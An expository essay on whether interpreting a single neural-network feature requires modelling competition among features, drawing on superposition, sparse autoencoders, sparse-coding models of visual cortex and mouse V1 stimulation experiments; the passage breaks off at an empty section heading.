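# Whether interpreting one feature requires modelling competition among all features

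## Two ways a feature's activation can be determined

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network computes its output by breaking the network into parts that a person can understand. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. These vectors are the model's activations. Researchers look in them for features, which are properties that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A feature usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further the vector reaches along that direction, the more active the feature is.

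Researchers often interpret one feature at a time. They collect the texts that activate it, name it and perhaps switch it off to see what changes. This procedure is safest if the feature's activation depends only on how well the input matches that feature. In some neuroscientists' models of the visual system, a unit's response also depends on how well other units already account for the same image, so the unit's own weights are not enough to predict its response.

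### Features that share space

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote the activation vector as a sum in which each active feature adds its own direction, scaled by how active it is. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more than m features must let some directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap of two directions is their inner product, which for directions of unit length equals the cosine of the angle between them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to pass five features through two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when the features were often active, but stored more than two, with overlapping directions, when they were rarely active. Large language models appear to use superposition extensively, and *Superposition Yields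 Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that they exhibit "strong superposition".

When there are more feature directions than dimensions, some of them must overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical lower bound on this overlap. For d directions of unit length in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in a plane, the minimum is 1.5, which is reached when they are 120 degrees apart. Overlap causes interference, because measuring the vector along one feature's direction also picks up every other active feature in proportion to its overlap with the first. Interference stays low while overlapping features seldom occur together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower and quantum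 physics, which few texts involve at once.

Some overlap is useful, though. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) revives a 1986 argument by Hinton and colleagues that when related features have related directions, what a network learns about one carries over to the other. If so, the features most easily confused with a given feature will often be similar to it in meaning, and these are also the most likely to appear in the same text.

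Superposition is the main link between neuroscience and interpretability. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) argue that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features up to a linear mixing. Sparse coding, a method with roots in models of the visual cortex, can then undo the mixing, and tests of human understanding can be used to check whether the result makes sense to people. An earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), included a simple test of whether features add up. The researchers gave a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activation vectors came close to the third. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat, and over ten such examples the match was better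 than a baseline in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels. Ten examples is a small sample, but most of the tools below rely on the idea that features add up.

### The tools that read features

A dictionary is a set of direction vectors whose weighted sum reconstructs an activation. Researchers usually learn one by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few dictionary directions. Each unit of the SAE, called a latent, is meant to represent one feature but may not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration from Anthropic, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Each SAE's encoder multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, so each latent's value comes from a single weighted sum of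 the input.

A linear probe is a simpler method, in which the researcher chooses a property in advance, labels examples of it and trains a linear classifier to detect it in the activations. Ablation tests a component's importance by removing or replacing its output and measuring how much the model's answer changes. An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output on one prompt.

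### Feedforward codes and inference codes

A unit's feedforward drive is the inner product of the input with that unit's weights. In a feedforward code, each unit's response depends only on its own drive, though the function may be nonlinear, such as a threshold below which the response is zero. In an inference code, the responses are chosen jointly to explain the input, so each depends on the others. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction for model neurons between "pointwise" nonlinearities, which act on one neuron at a time, and "population" nonlinearities, which involve the whole layer.

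An everyday example shows why the second kind is useful. *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* (Chalk, Masset and colleagues, 2017) describes hearing a ring that could come from the doorbell or a mobile phone. Feeling a vibration in your pocket makes the phone more likely and a visitor less likely, although the vibration is not itself evidence about the door. This is called explaining away, where support for one cause falls because another cause accounts for the same evidence. The doorbell and the phone compete because either could account for the ring. The phone cannot produce a knock, so a knock should still count as evidence of a visitor even while the phone vibrates. If a listener had separate detectors for the door and the phone, and each added up only its own cues, the door detector would wrongly report a visitor every time the phone rang.

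### A worked example with two directions

Two units in a plane are enough to make the difference exact. Let unit 1 have the direction f1 = (1, 0) and unit 2 the direction f2 = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1 and their overlap is 0.8. For an input s, the inference code consists of the two responses a1 and a2, neither of them negative, that minimise

½ ‖s − a1·f1 − a2·f2‖² + 0.1·(a1 + a2).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the input. The second adds 0.1 times the total activity, which favours codes with few active units. Paiton and colleagues use an objective of this form for their model neurons. At its minimum, each unit's response equals its drive, minus the other unit's response times the overlap, minus 0.1, with negative results replaced by zero. The comparable feedforward unit subtracts only the 0.1 from its drive and also replaces negative results with zero.

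We now take two inputs, a moderate amount of the first feature (0.8 f1) and a full amount of the second (f2).

| Input | Drive of unit 1 | Drive of unit 2 | Feedforward code (a1, a2) | Inference code (a1, a2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 f1 = (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.7, 0.54 | 0.7, 0 |
| f2 = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0, 0.9 |

Unit 1 has the same drive on both inputs, because they differ only in their second coordinate and f1 is zero there. On the first input, unit 1 settles at 0.7, which leaves unit 2 with 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.08. This is less than the penalty, so unit 2 stays inactive. On the second input, unit 2 settles at 0.9, which leaves unit 1 with 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. This is again less than the penalty, so unit 1 stays inactive. The total cost for the second input is 0.095 with unit 2 alone, compared with at least 0.255 with unit 1 alone.

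The inference code thus gives unit 1 a response of 0.7 in one case and 0 in the other, although its drive is 0.8 in both. No function of that drive alone can produce both responses, because a function returns only one value for each input. Unit 1's response also depends on unit 2.

Different weights can help on some inputs. A feedforward unit with weights (1, −1.2) and the same threshold gives the desired 0.7 and 0 on these two inputs, but on the input (0.8, −0.3) it gives 1.06 where the inference code gives 0.7. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for a closely related probabilistic model.

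The example also depends on the dictionary. The answer "unit 1 is silent" is right if f2 is a real feature of the data. If the true second direction were (0, 1) instead, the same input would be a mixture of two unrelated features, and the inference code would give 0.7 to unit 1 and 0.5 to the other. A researcher who models competition has to know the competing features, and an error in one feature's direction can cause errors in the activations inferred for its neighbours.

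Not every overlap requires competition. If f1 and f2 had an overlap of 0.1 or less, the threshold alone would keep the wrong unit inactive on both inputs, and the two codes would agree. Shi and colleagues analyse a more extreme case, in which two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. Each is active independently with probability p. A feedforward decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are active and cancel out. It recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 99% when p is 0.01, while a purely linear decoder recovers at most half. The need for competition therefore depends as much on how often features are active together as on how closely their directions align.

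### Where competition can arise in a transformer

Transformer language models alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Neurons within a standard MLP layer do not compete, because no neuron's value is used to compute another's. On a given input, they therefore form a feedforward code. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes the layer's output as a sum over neurons, each of which compares the input with its own stored pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector scaled by that function's output. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the nonlinearity as "element-wise", meaning that it applies to each neuron separately. *Softmax Linear Units* describes an exception, an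 older Anthropic design that put a softmax into the MLP layer. The softmax made each neuron's activation depend on the others, and the design increased the share of neurons that people could readily interpret.

Every standard attention layer divides attention among earlier tokens using softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. A higher score for one token therefore lowers the weight of all the others. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to divisive normalisation, a model of neurons in the primary visual cortex in which each neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of a population. Layer normalisation has a related effect because it rescales the whole activation vector by a factor that depends on the vector's size. Edin, Christensen and colleagues point out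 in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) that a larger contribution from one component therefore shrinks the share of every other. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation that follows an ablation to this rescaling.

Softmax and layer normalisation suppress everything else together, whether or not it is related, so neither is explaining away in the strict sense. Explaining away is selective, as in the two-unit example. Suppression there is proportional to overlap, so a unit loses support only to units that could account for the same input.

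Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a later layer can selectively cancel part of what an earlier layer wrote by adding an opposing vector. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found late MLP layers in a language model that lower the probability of whichever next token is currently most likely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found components in four newer models that oppose an earlier neuron's signal even in the unmodified models, and called them counterweights. This opposition runs forward through the layers and involves no back-and-forth between units of one layer, but a researcher who looks only at the earlier feature will still misjudge how much of its signal reaches the output.

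### Two questions and four uses

People who ask whether features compete often conflate two questions. The first is whether the model computes the feature by having rival features suppress one another. The second is whether the method used to read the feature must compare rival explanations to get the right value.

The answers can differ. A layer may compute each of its neurons independently and still output a vector in which overlapping features are mixed, so that only a method that compares explanations can separate them. Conversely, a model may resolve the competition between two features in its early layers and write the remaining feature along a direction with little interference from others, where a simple probe will find it.

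A feature's activation can be determined by per-sample or amortised inference. Per-sample inference solves an optimisation problem for each input, as in the worked example. Amortised inference trains an encoder once and then predicts the code in a single pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes the standard SAE as an amortised approximation to the sparse coding problem. According to Shi and colleagues, per-sample sparse optimisation in theory needs a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to the number of features active at once, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a number that grows roughly with the square of how many are active.

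Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because they worried that more powerful iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. They expected an SAE's encoder to have similar power to an MLP layer because the two resemble each other. The objection is strong for anyone who wants to know what the model uses, but much weaker for someone who only wants to know what the text contains, since a monitor may use information that the model ignores.

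What a researcher needs from a feature therefore matters, and we can distinguish four uses. Bricken and colleagues list most of them among the things a good decomposition makes possible.

- **Labelling** a feature means describing the inputs that activate it. In the worked example, someone who collected strong activations of the feedforward unit 1 would find both inputs in the pile and might give the unit a label broad enough to cover two features. The inference code would leave only the first.
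- **Detecting** a feature means deciding whether it is present in a particular input. The feedforward unit reports 0.7 on an input that contains only f2. How much harm this does depends on how often f2 occurs where the detector is in use.
- **Tracing** a feature's causes means finding out why it took the value it did. In the inference code, unit 1 is silent on f2 because unit 2 is active. An account that lists only the inputs to unit 1 arrives at a drive of 0.8 and cannot explain the silence.
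- **Changing** a feature means removing or amplifying it to alter what the model does. Here the rivals can respond. If a researcher deletes unit 2 while the input is f2 and lets the inference code settle again, unit 1 rises from 0 to 0.7. The squared reconstruction error comes to 0.37; had unit 1 stayed at zero, it would have been 1. Measured by that error, the deletion makes unit 2 look less than half as important as it was, because its rival has taken over part of the work.

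## Model visual neurons with and without lateral competition

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to process visual input, and many of its neurons respond best to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. Computer models of these neurons are useful for studying competition because a researcher can give two model units the same weights, let only one compete with its neighbours, and compare their responses to the same images. Paiton and colleagues made this comparison on natural images. Their competing units come from sparse coding, a theory of V1 that Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996.

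### Sparse coding and the locally competitive algorithm

Sparse coding treats a patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns plus noise. If s is the list of the patch's P pixel values, then s = Φa + ε, where Φ holds the N patterns of the dictionary, a holds the N responses and ε is the noise. Knowing the dictionary is not enough to read off the responses, because when N is larger than P many combinations of patterns add up to the same patch. The model chooses the combination that minimises

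E = ½‖s − Φa‖² + λ·Σ C(aᵢ).

This objective has the same form as the one in the earlier two-direction example, but with hundreds of units instead of two. Paiton and colleagues also set the penalty C(aᵢ) equal to the response aᵢ, and λ, which was 0.1 in that example, sets how strongly activity is penalized.

The formula leaves open how a network of neurons could find the minimum. Christopher Rozell and colleagues offered an answer in 2008 with the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). Each LCA unit has an internal state u, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and a response a, which the other units receive. The state of unit k changes over time according to

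τ · du_k/dt = b_k − Σ G_kn·a_n − u_k,

where the sum runs over all the other units and τ sets the speed. The term b_k is the unit's feedforward drive. G_kn is the overlap between the patterns of units k and n, so every other unit subtracts its own response multiplied by that overlap. The final term is a leak, which pulls the state back towards zero. The response is u − λ when the state exceeds λ, and zero otherwise.

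An inactive unit therefore does not suppress other units, however large their overlap. Where two patterns have a negative overlap, the same term excites instead of suppressing, as Zhu and Rozell (2013) point out in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*. The network has strong convergence guarantees, according to *Modeling Inhibitory Interneurons in Efficient Sensory Coding Models*, so it reaches the minimum if it runs for long enough. More recently, Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Brain-like variational inference*, derived a spiking network from a general principle of probabilistic inference, and its units also combine a drive, lateral suppression and a leak.

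Competition affects the weights as well as the responses. For each image patch in training, the weights of every active unit move towards the part of the patch missing from the current reconstruction, in proportion to the unit's response. If competition reduces a unit's response to zero, its weights don't change for that patch.

### The settled state and the number of rivals

Once the states stop changing, the left side of the equation is zero and u_k equals the drive minus the suppression. Applying the threshold gives the rule from the two-direction example, now for any number of units:

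a_k = max(0, b_k − Σ G_kn·a_n − λ),

where the sum now needs to include only the other active units, since inactive ones contribute nothing. Suppose a dictionary has a thousand units, of which twenty are active on some image and three of those overlap with unit k. Three numbers then account for the whole difference between what unit k does and what it would do alone.

This makes the problem look smaller than it is, because the responses on the right-hand side are also unknown. Call the set of active units S. For patterns of length 1, the settled responses in S satisfy one linear equation each:

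G_S · a_S = b_S − λ,

where G_S is the table of overlaps among the active units, with ones on its diagonal, and λ comes off every drive. Solving for unit k involves every active unit that a chain of overlaps connects to it, including units with which it has no overlap of its own. The set S must also be the right one. For each inactive unit j, the drive b_j minus the suppression from S must come to no more than λ, and this condition covers every remaining unit in the dictionary. A network of 768 units has about 10²³¹ possible active sets. The LCA avoids searching through them by letting all the units adjust at once.

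Three units are enough to show how far one unit's influence can spread. Unit 2 has an overlap of 0.6 with both unit 1 and unit 3, units 1 and 3 do not overlap with each other, and λ is 0.1. The two images below give units 1 and 2 the same drives.

| Drives of units 1, 2, 3 | Active units | Settled responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.0, 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 1 and 3 | 0.7, 0, 0.9 |

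On the second image, units 1 and 3 together silence unit 2, and unit 1's response nearly triples. Unit 3 causes this increase even though it doesn't overlap with unit 1. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition, and Zhu and Rozell suggest it as one reason why a stimulus sometimes raises a unit's response in their network when one would expect suppression.

A researcher who knows the settled responses can therefore explain any one unit's value using the few active units that overlap with it. If the researcher has only the image, any unit in the dictionary might matter, because it could change which units are active.

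A competing unit can have different effective weights for every active set it belongs to, so one list of weights may not describe it. While the active set stays the same, each response is a linear function of the image, but the weights of that function are generally not the unit's own. In the first row of the table, unit 1 responds as though its weights were (f1 − 0.6·f2)/0.64, where f1 and f2 are the patterns of units 1 and 2. In the second row, its effective weights are simply f1.

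### Flat and curved response surfaces

Paiton and colleagues compare units by their iso-response surfaces. An iso-response surface is the set of images that produce the same response in a given unit, much as a contour line on a map joins points of the same height. For images of 256 pixels, the surface generally has 255 dimensions.

A unit that computes g(w·s) projects the image s onto its weights w, then applies a pointwise function g. Adding a change e at right angles to w leaves the response the same for any g, because w·e is zero. The unit's surfaces of equal response are therefore flat and at right angles to w. Replacing a threshold with a sigmoid changes the response on each surface but cannot bend the surface. Because e can be any size, an image can move very far from the unit's pattern without changing the response.

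The same change has a different effect on a unit with competitors. It doesn't change the unit's own drive, but in a dictionary with more patterns than pixels it will change the drive of some other unit, and therefore the suppression. As the image moves away from the unit's preferred pattern, competitors that match the new image better usually become more active, and the unit's response falls. Restoring the response takes more of the unit's own pattern, so the surface bends away from the origin. Vision researchers call this exo-origin curvature. In *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons*, Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016) associate it with suppressive effects that a neuron's receptive field does not predict, and curvature in the opposite direction with invariance (tolerance of changes to the image). In a fully settled LCA, the surface is made of flat pieces, one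 for each active set, that meet at corners where a unit switches on or off.

Vilankar and Field (2017), in *Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons*, gave the name hyperselectivity to the drop in a neuron's response as a stimulus departs from the neuron's best one. They distinguish it from classic selectivity, which concerns only which stimulus is best. Two neurons can prefer the same pattern but differ greatly in how many other patterns excite them.

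### Curvature, gratings and natural images

Vilankar and Field had measured curvature for pairs of model neurons, and Paiton and colleagues wanted to know how common it was across a whole network. They trained LCAs on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural scenes, using networks of 512, 1,024 and 2,560 units, or two, four and ten times the number of pixels. From each network they drew 100 units at random and examined each unit in 600 planes cut through the space of images. One axis of each plane was the unit's own weights. In 300 of the planes, the second axis was the part of another unit's weights at right angles to the first unit's weights. In the other 300, it was a random direction at right angles to those weights. A grid of 900 images covered each plane, so each network processed 54 million images. The researchers then fitted a quadratic curve to the contour at half the maximum response and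 took the coefficient of the squared term as the curvature.

Nearly all the planes relevant to the data showed curvature away from the origin, and larger dictionaries showed more of it. The design somewhat favoured this result, because the planes passed through a second unit's weights, where the paper notes that competition is most likely, and the fit used only one side of each plane and its mirror image. The trend with size is also slightly confounded, because λ was 0.55 in the smallest network and 0.8 in the two larger ones. Comparing the networks with 1,024 and 2,560 units avoids this problem, since they had the same λ.

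The next experiment used gratings, striped patterns that physiologists have long used to test V1 neurons. The researchers compared three networks, each with 768 units and 256-pixel inputs: a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with a pointwise sigmoid, and an LCA. They showed every unit gratings at 16 orientations and 8 phases, using the stripe width that best suited its weights, and summarised its responses by their circular variance. This measure represents each orientation as an arrow whose length is the unit's mean response and whose angle is twice the orientation, so that 0 and 180 degrees coincide. The circular variance is 1 minus the ratio of the length of the arrows' vector sum to their total length. It ranges from 0 for a unit that responds to only one orientation to 1 for a unit that responds equally to all of them.

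All three networks learned patterns resembling small oriented edges, and the LCA units were the most selective. But training also gave each network different weights, so competition was not the only difference between them. Paiton and colleagues tested whether the LCA units were more selective only because they had learned finer stripes, and found that they were more selective at every stripe width.

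For the test on natural images, the researchers removed the difference in weights by copying the LCA's weights into a linear network. They then counted the patches that drove each unit in both networks to at least half its maximum response. (The test set is 100,000 patches in the main text and 10,000 in the appendix.) The competing units reached half their maximum on fewer patches than the linear units did, and those patches lay at a smaller angle to the units' weights. Enlarging the dictionary made the competing units slightly more selective but left the linear ones about the same.

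This comparison still has one gap, because the linear units had no threshold and a threshold alone would also shorten the list. If B is a unit's largest drive, a linear unit passes half its maximum when its drive reaches B/2, while a unit that subtracts λ passes it at (B + λ)/2. With the values of λ in these networks, the difference is at most 0.4, which is minor if the largest drives are many times that. A third network with the same weights and a threshold but no competition would have settled this. The curvature result does not have this problem, since no threshold on a single projection can produce a bend.

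### Reading a unit from its weights or its tuning curve

The natural-image test supports the earlier point about labelling. With lateral competition, the images that most excite a unit resemble its pattern more closely, so the unit is easier to name, but its own weights predict its response less accurately.

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of a simple stimulus, such as the angle of a grating. It can mislead with or without competition. Paiton and colleagues describe a linear filter with a very elongated pattern. It would have a narrow tuning curve for gratings, and a physiologist might well conclude that only lines at one angle excite it. But a patch with no orientation and high enough contrast could excite the filter as much as a medium-contrast line at that angle, so the curve is narrow because of the choice of stimuli.

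When units compete, simple stimuli can even give the wrong pattern of weights. If a neuron is linear, its responses to single spots of light, one per location, give an exact map of its weights. Vilankar and Field show that curvature makes such maps, and maps made with gratings, systematically wrong. Even the two directions from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), produce a large error. Lighting the first pixel alone produces no response in unit 2, because unit 1 matches that image better. Lighting the second pixel alone produces a response of 0.5. The resulting map points along (0, 1), 53 degrees away from unit 2's true weights, even though the image of unit length that excites it most is still (0.8, 0.6).

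Errors of that size may be unusual in a network trained on natural scenes. Zhu and Rozell used sparse dots to map the units of their own LCA and report that the maps supported treating dictionary patterns as receptive fields. They did not publish the maps, so the typical error is hard to judge.

### Suppression from outside the receptive field

A V1 neuron's classical receptive field is the part of the visual scene where a stimulus on its own can change the neuron's response. A stimulus outside that region has little effect alone but can alter the response to one inside it. Physiologists have documented many of these non-classical effects and have often explained each one separately. Zhu and Rozell tested whether competition could explain them together. They repeated the published V1 experiments on 72 units of an LCA with four times as many patterns as pixels, using the same settings throughout.

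End-stopping is the simplest of these effects. Some neurons respond more strongly as a bar of light lengthens, up to a certain point, and then less as it lengthens further. Extending the bar past a unit's pattern need not reduce the drive to that unit, so the unit's weights alone do not predict the decline. In the LCA, the unit whose pattern fits a short bar describes that bar most efficiently. When the bar lengthens, units whose patterns fit it better become active and suppress the first unit.

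The network also reproduced surround suppression, in which a larger patch of grating weakens the response, and cross-orientation suppression, in which adding stripes at right angles to the preferred ones weakens it. Cross-orientation suppression was weaker than in living animals. When the crossed stripes were added, cat neurons kept on average 11% of their original response if the preferred grating was faint and 71% if it was strong, while model units kept 59% and 95%. The image size that best excited a model unit also changed less than in animals, growing by a factor of 1.16 when contrast fell, compared with 2.3 in one study of monkeys.

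V1 neurons respond to about the same range of orientations at high contrast as at low contrast, although a simple threshold would let through a wider range when the input is stronger. Zhu and Rozell also attribute this to competition, from units that need not overlap much with the neuron they suppress. The suppression from each competitor is its overlap multiplied by its activity, so a strongly active unit with a small overlap can matter as much as a weakly active one with a large overlap. A researcher who looked for competitors by overlap alone would miss some of the important ones.

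The resemblance to cortex depended on stopping the competition early. When Zhu and Rozell ran the network for more steps, or found the minimum with a conventional algorithm, far more units showed strong surround suppression than physiologists report. The PC/BC model, which has a different objective from sparse coding, also produces most of the same effects in single units, although nobody had shown that it matched how those effects vary across a population.

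The model also simplifies the wiring of real cortex, which routes much of its inhibition through separate inhibitory neurons. Zhu and Rozell (2012) found in *Biologically realistic excitatory and inhibitory cell properties* that an LCA of 2,048 units could do the same and keep its non-classical effects. But the network lacks much of the anatomy of a real brain, as Paiton (2019) acknowledges in *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm*.

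### Small changes to the image

Curvature also affects how an image changes when someone alters it to excite a unit. The response rises fastest at right angles to the iso-response surface. For a pointwise unit, this direction is always parallel to the weights, so the result is the original image with some of the unit's pattern added. For a competing unit, the path bends towards the weight vector and then follows it, which also removes whatever was exciting the rivals and makes the final image look more like the unit's pattern. This matters to researchers who use such a search to discover what a unit represents, because with a pointwise unit much of the final image may be left over from the starting image.

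Paiton and colleagues argued that the same geometry should protect a classifier from adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image chosen to make a network misclassify it. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits and on small greyscale photographs, with and without an LCA as the first layer, then altered test images until the classifier was 90% confident of a wrong answer. In all but one comparison, the networks with an LCA required a larger change. This is weaker evidence about competition than the curvature measurements, because the first layers also differed in training. The LCA layer learned its patterns without labels, while the ordinary layer learned with them. The LCA networks were also slightly less accurate on the photographs, at 56% against 61% in one pairing.

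Luther and Seung (2022) later found the opposite tendency, concluding in *Sensitivity of Sparse Codes to Image Distortions* that sensitivity to distortion seems to be a basic property of sparse codes. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar known example, did worse on the codes than on the original images. They attribute the sensitivity to combinations of active patterns that nearly cancel out, so a large change in the responses makes little difference to the image.

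The equations for the settled state show how this happens. When two units with an overlap of g are both active, each responds to the image through effective weights of length 1/√(1 − g²). This length is 1.7 for an overlap of 0.8 and 3.2 for an overlap of 0.95, compared with 1 for a unit on its own. A small distortion in the wrong direction can therefore shift a lot of activity from one unit to the other. The two findings are compatible because competition makes a unit insensitive to changes that a competing unit accounts for better, but amplifies its response to changes that help to distinguish two active competitors. The second effect is a bigger problem for someone interpreting a single unit, because the unit's value can change noticeably between two images that look almost the same.

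### Stacked layers can also bend the surface

Paiton and colleagues raise an objection to their own contrast between the two kinds of unit. Pointwise units are guaranteed to have flat surfaces only in a single layer, and several layers of them can produce curved ones. Their example is a model of colour-sensitive neurons in monkey V1 that applies a nonlinear function to each input and then adds the results. If that function is the square, the images that produce a given response form a sphere. Field and Vilanker, in *Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity in the tuning of V1 neurons*, also include some cascades of linear and nonlinear stages among the models with hyperselectivity.

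The objection extends beyond these examples to the LCA itself, which a computer runs as a series of steps. Each step combines the drives with the current states and responses, then applies a threshold to each unit separately. Paiton and colleagues used 75 steps for their 768-unit network. A 75-layer feedforward network with the same weights in every layer, and the image supplied to each, could carry out those steps and produce identical output. Paiton and colleagues reply that a deep network could in principle learn to do this, but the usual training objectives do not measure whether it does, so there is no guarantee that it will. Lateral connections build the competition in, and may do so with fewer units on suitable hardware.

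For interpretability, this means that whether a neuron's surfaces are flat or curved depends on which input is considered. An MLP neuron in the twentieth layer of a language model has flat surfaces as a function of the vector that enters its layer, so anyone who can record that vector can predict the neuron's value without modelling competition. The same neuron can have surfaces of almost any shape as a function of the text, because nineteen layers of processing come first. Predicting its value from the text therefore requires accounting for any competition those layers have learned to carry out.

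A curved surface therefore does not prove lateral competition. No set of responses to images can show whether the units compete, because the 75-layer version of the network would give the same responses. An experimenter can test for competition by holding the image constant and forcing one unit to respond more strongly. In an LCA, active units whose patterns overlap positively with that unit's pattern will at first respond less, in proportion to the overlap. In a layer of pointwise units, the other units' responses will not change.

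## Stimulating single neurons in the visual cortex

In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1* (2019), Chettih and Harvey ran this kind of test in living mice. They made one V1 neuron fire more while the mouse looked at a fixed pattern, and measured how the activity of the neurons around it changed. They call this method influence mapping.

The experiments were in layer 2/3, an upper layer of the cortex whose input from layer 4 already carries information about orientation. Neuroscientists had two hypotheses about what layer 2/3 does with that input. The feature amplification hypothesis was that a neuron's activity excites similarly tuned neurons more than others, which would make weak responses larger and more reliable. The main evidence for it was the anatomical finding that excitatory neurons with similar tuning connect directly to each other more often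 and more strongly. The feature competition hypothesis was that a neuron suppresses similarly tuned neurons more than others, as sparse coding predicts.

Earlier data could not settle the matter. Wiring maps tend to miss indirect connections, such as an excitatory neuron driving an inhibitory neuron that suppresses a third. Recordings can show that the activity of two neurons rises and falls together, but not whether one affects the other or both respond to a shared input.

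### How influence mapping works

In each recording area, Chettih and Harvey gave a sparse set of about 20 to 60 excitatory neurons a protein that makes a cell fire when laser light hits it. A second protein, which brightens when a neuron is active, let them record about 300 cells at a time. Once a second, an awake mouse saw a faint drifting grating (10% contrast) for half a second, and the laser stimulated one neuron as the grating appeared. In separate recordings from nine cells, in anaesthetised mice with nothing on the screen, stimulation added about six spikes in a quarter of a second. This disturbance was modest, leaving the stimulated neurons slightly less active than when the mouse saw their preferred grating at higher contrast.

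Stray laser light could excite other cells, so on some trials the researchers aimed at control sites with no light-sensitive neuron. They also excluded pairs of neurons less than 25 micrometres apart. To measure influence, they took a neighbour's response on each stimulation trial and subtracted its average response to the same grating on control trials. They divided this difference by its standard deviation, then averaged over trials. An influence of −0.01 means that the neighbour's activity fell by an average of one hundredth of that standard deviation. The full dataset covers 518 stimulated neurons, 295 control sites and 153,689 pairs, from ten mice.

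### Small effects across many cells

The stimulated neurons were all excitatory, but on average they suppressed their neighbours. The typical effect of one neuron on another was 2.1% of the second neuron's trial-to-trial variability, or 5.4% of its average activity. Some neighbours became more active and others less, so the activity of the whole population fell by only about 0.5%.

An effect this small is very hard to measure in a single pair. The average of n trials has a standard error of 1/√n in these units, so the error shrinks to 0.021 only after about 2,300 trials. Chettih and Harvey estimated that getting a signal as large as the noise would take around 2,500 repeats, and they had 150 to 200. Only 0.15% of pairs were individually significant. The evidence for competition therefore comes from trends across thousands of pairs and does not identify which neurons compete with which. A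 few strong connections do not explain the trends, because removing the pairs with the largest effects left the results much the same.

### Separating tuning from distance

Comparing similar pairs with dissimilar ones would have been misleading, because neurons close together tend to have more correlated activity, and distance itself affected how neurons influenced each other. Neurons less than 70 micrometres apart excited each other on average, suppression was greatest at around 110 micrometres, and excitation and suppression balanced out beyond 300.

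In sessions without stimulation, the researchers showed gratings of random direction, stripe width and speed, and fitted a tuning model to each neuron. The model gave two measures of similarity for each pair. Signal correlation measures how similarly the two neurons' predicted responses vary from one stimulus to another. Noise correlation measures whether their actual responses depart from the predictions in the same direction on the same trials. For the roughly 65,000 pairs with good tuning models, they fitted a regression of the form

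influence = distance terms + β_s · signal correlation + β_n · noise correlation + interactions.

Each coefficient gives the change in influence associated with a change in one measure when the others are held constant. β_s was negative (p = 0.0004), which supports competition rather than amplification, and there was no sign that it varied with distance. β_n was positive, mainly because of nearby pairs. The researchers also replaced signal correlation with similarity in one property at a time. They found competition for orientation and the grating's temporal frequency, but not for stripe width or the mouse's running speed, although many neurons were clearly tuned to those two properties.

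When the grating matched the stimulated neuron's preferred orientation, stimulation also reduced the other neurons' response along the activity pattern typical of that orientation by about 2%. Activity along the patterns for other orientations did not change significantly. A decoder that guessed the orientation from the other neurons became about 2% less accurate. Under explaining away, extra activity in the stimulated neuron should reduce the support for the same orientation in the rest. The drop does not mean that competition makes vision worse, because the decoder excluded the stimulated neuron.

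The exception was the 5% of pairs with the most extreme correlations in overall activity, positive or negative, where similar tuning went with excitation instead of suppression. The most strongly correlated neurons excited each other, and those with strongly opposed activity suppressed each other most. Sparse coding predicts the reverse, because nearly identical units overlap most and so should suppress each other most. Chettih and Harvey suggest that the competitors may be small pools of neurons, with excitation inside each pool. If so, a single neuron is sometimes the wrong unit for modelling competition.

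### Excitatory wiring can produce suppression

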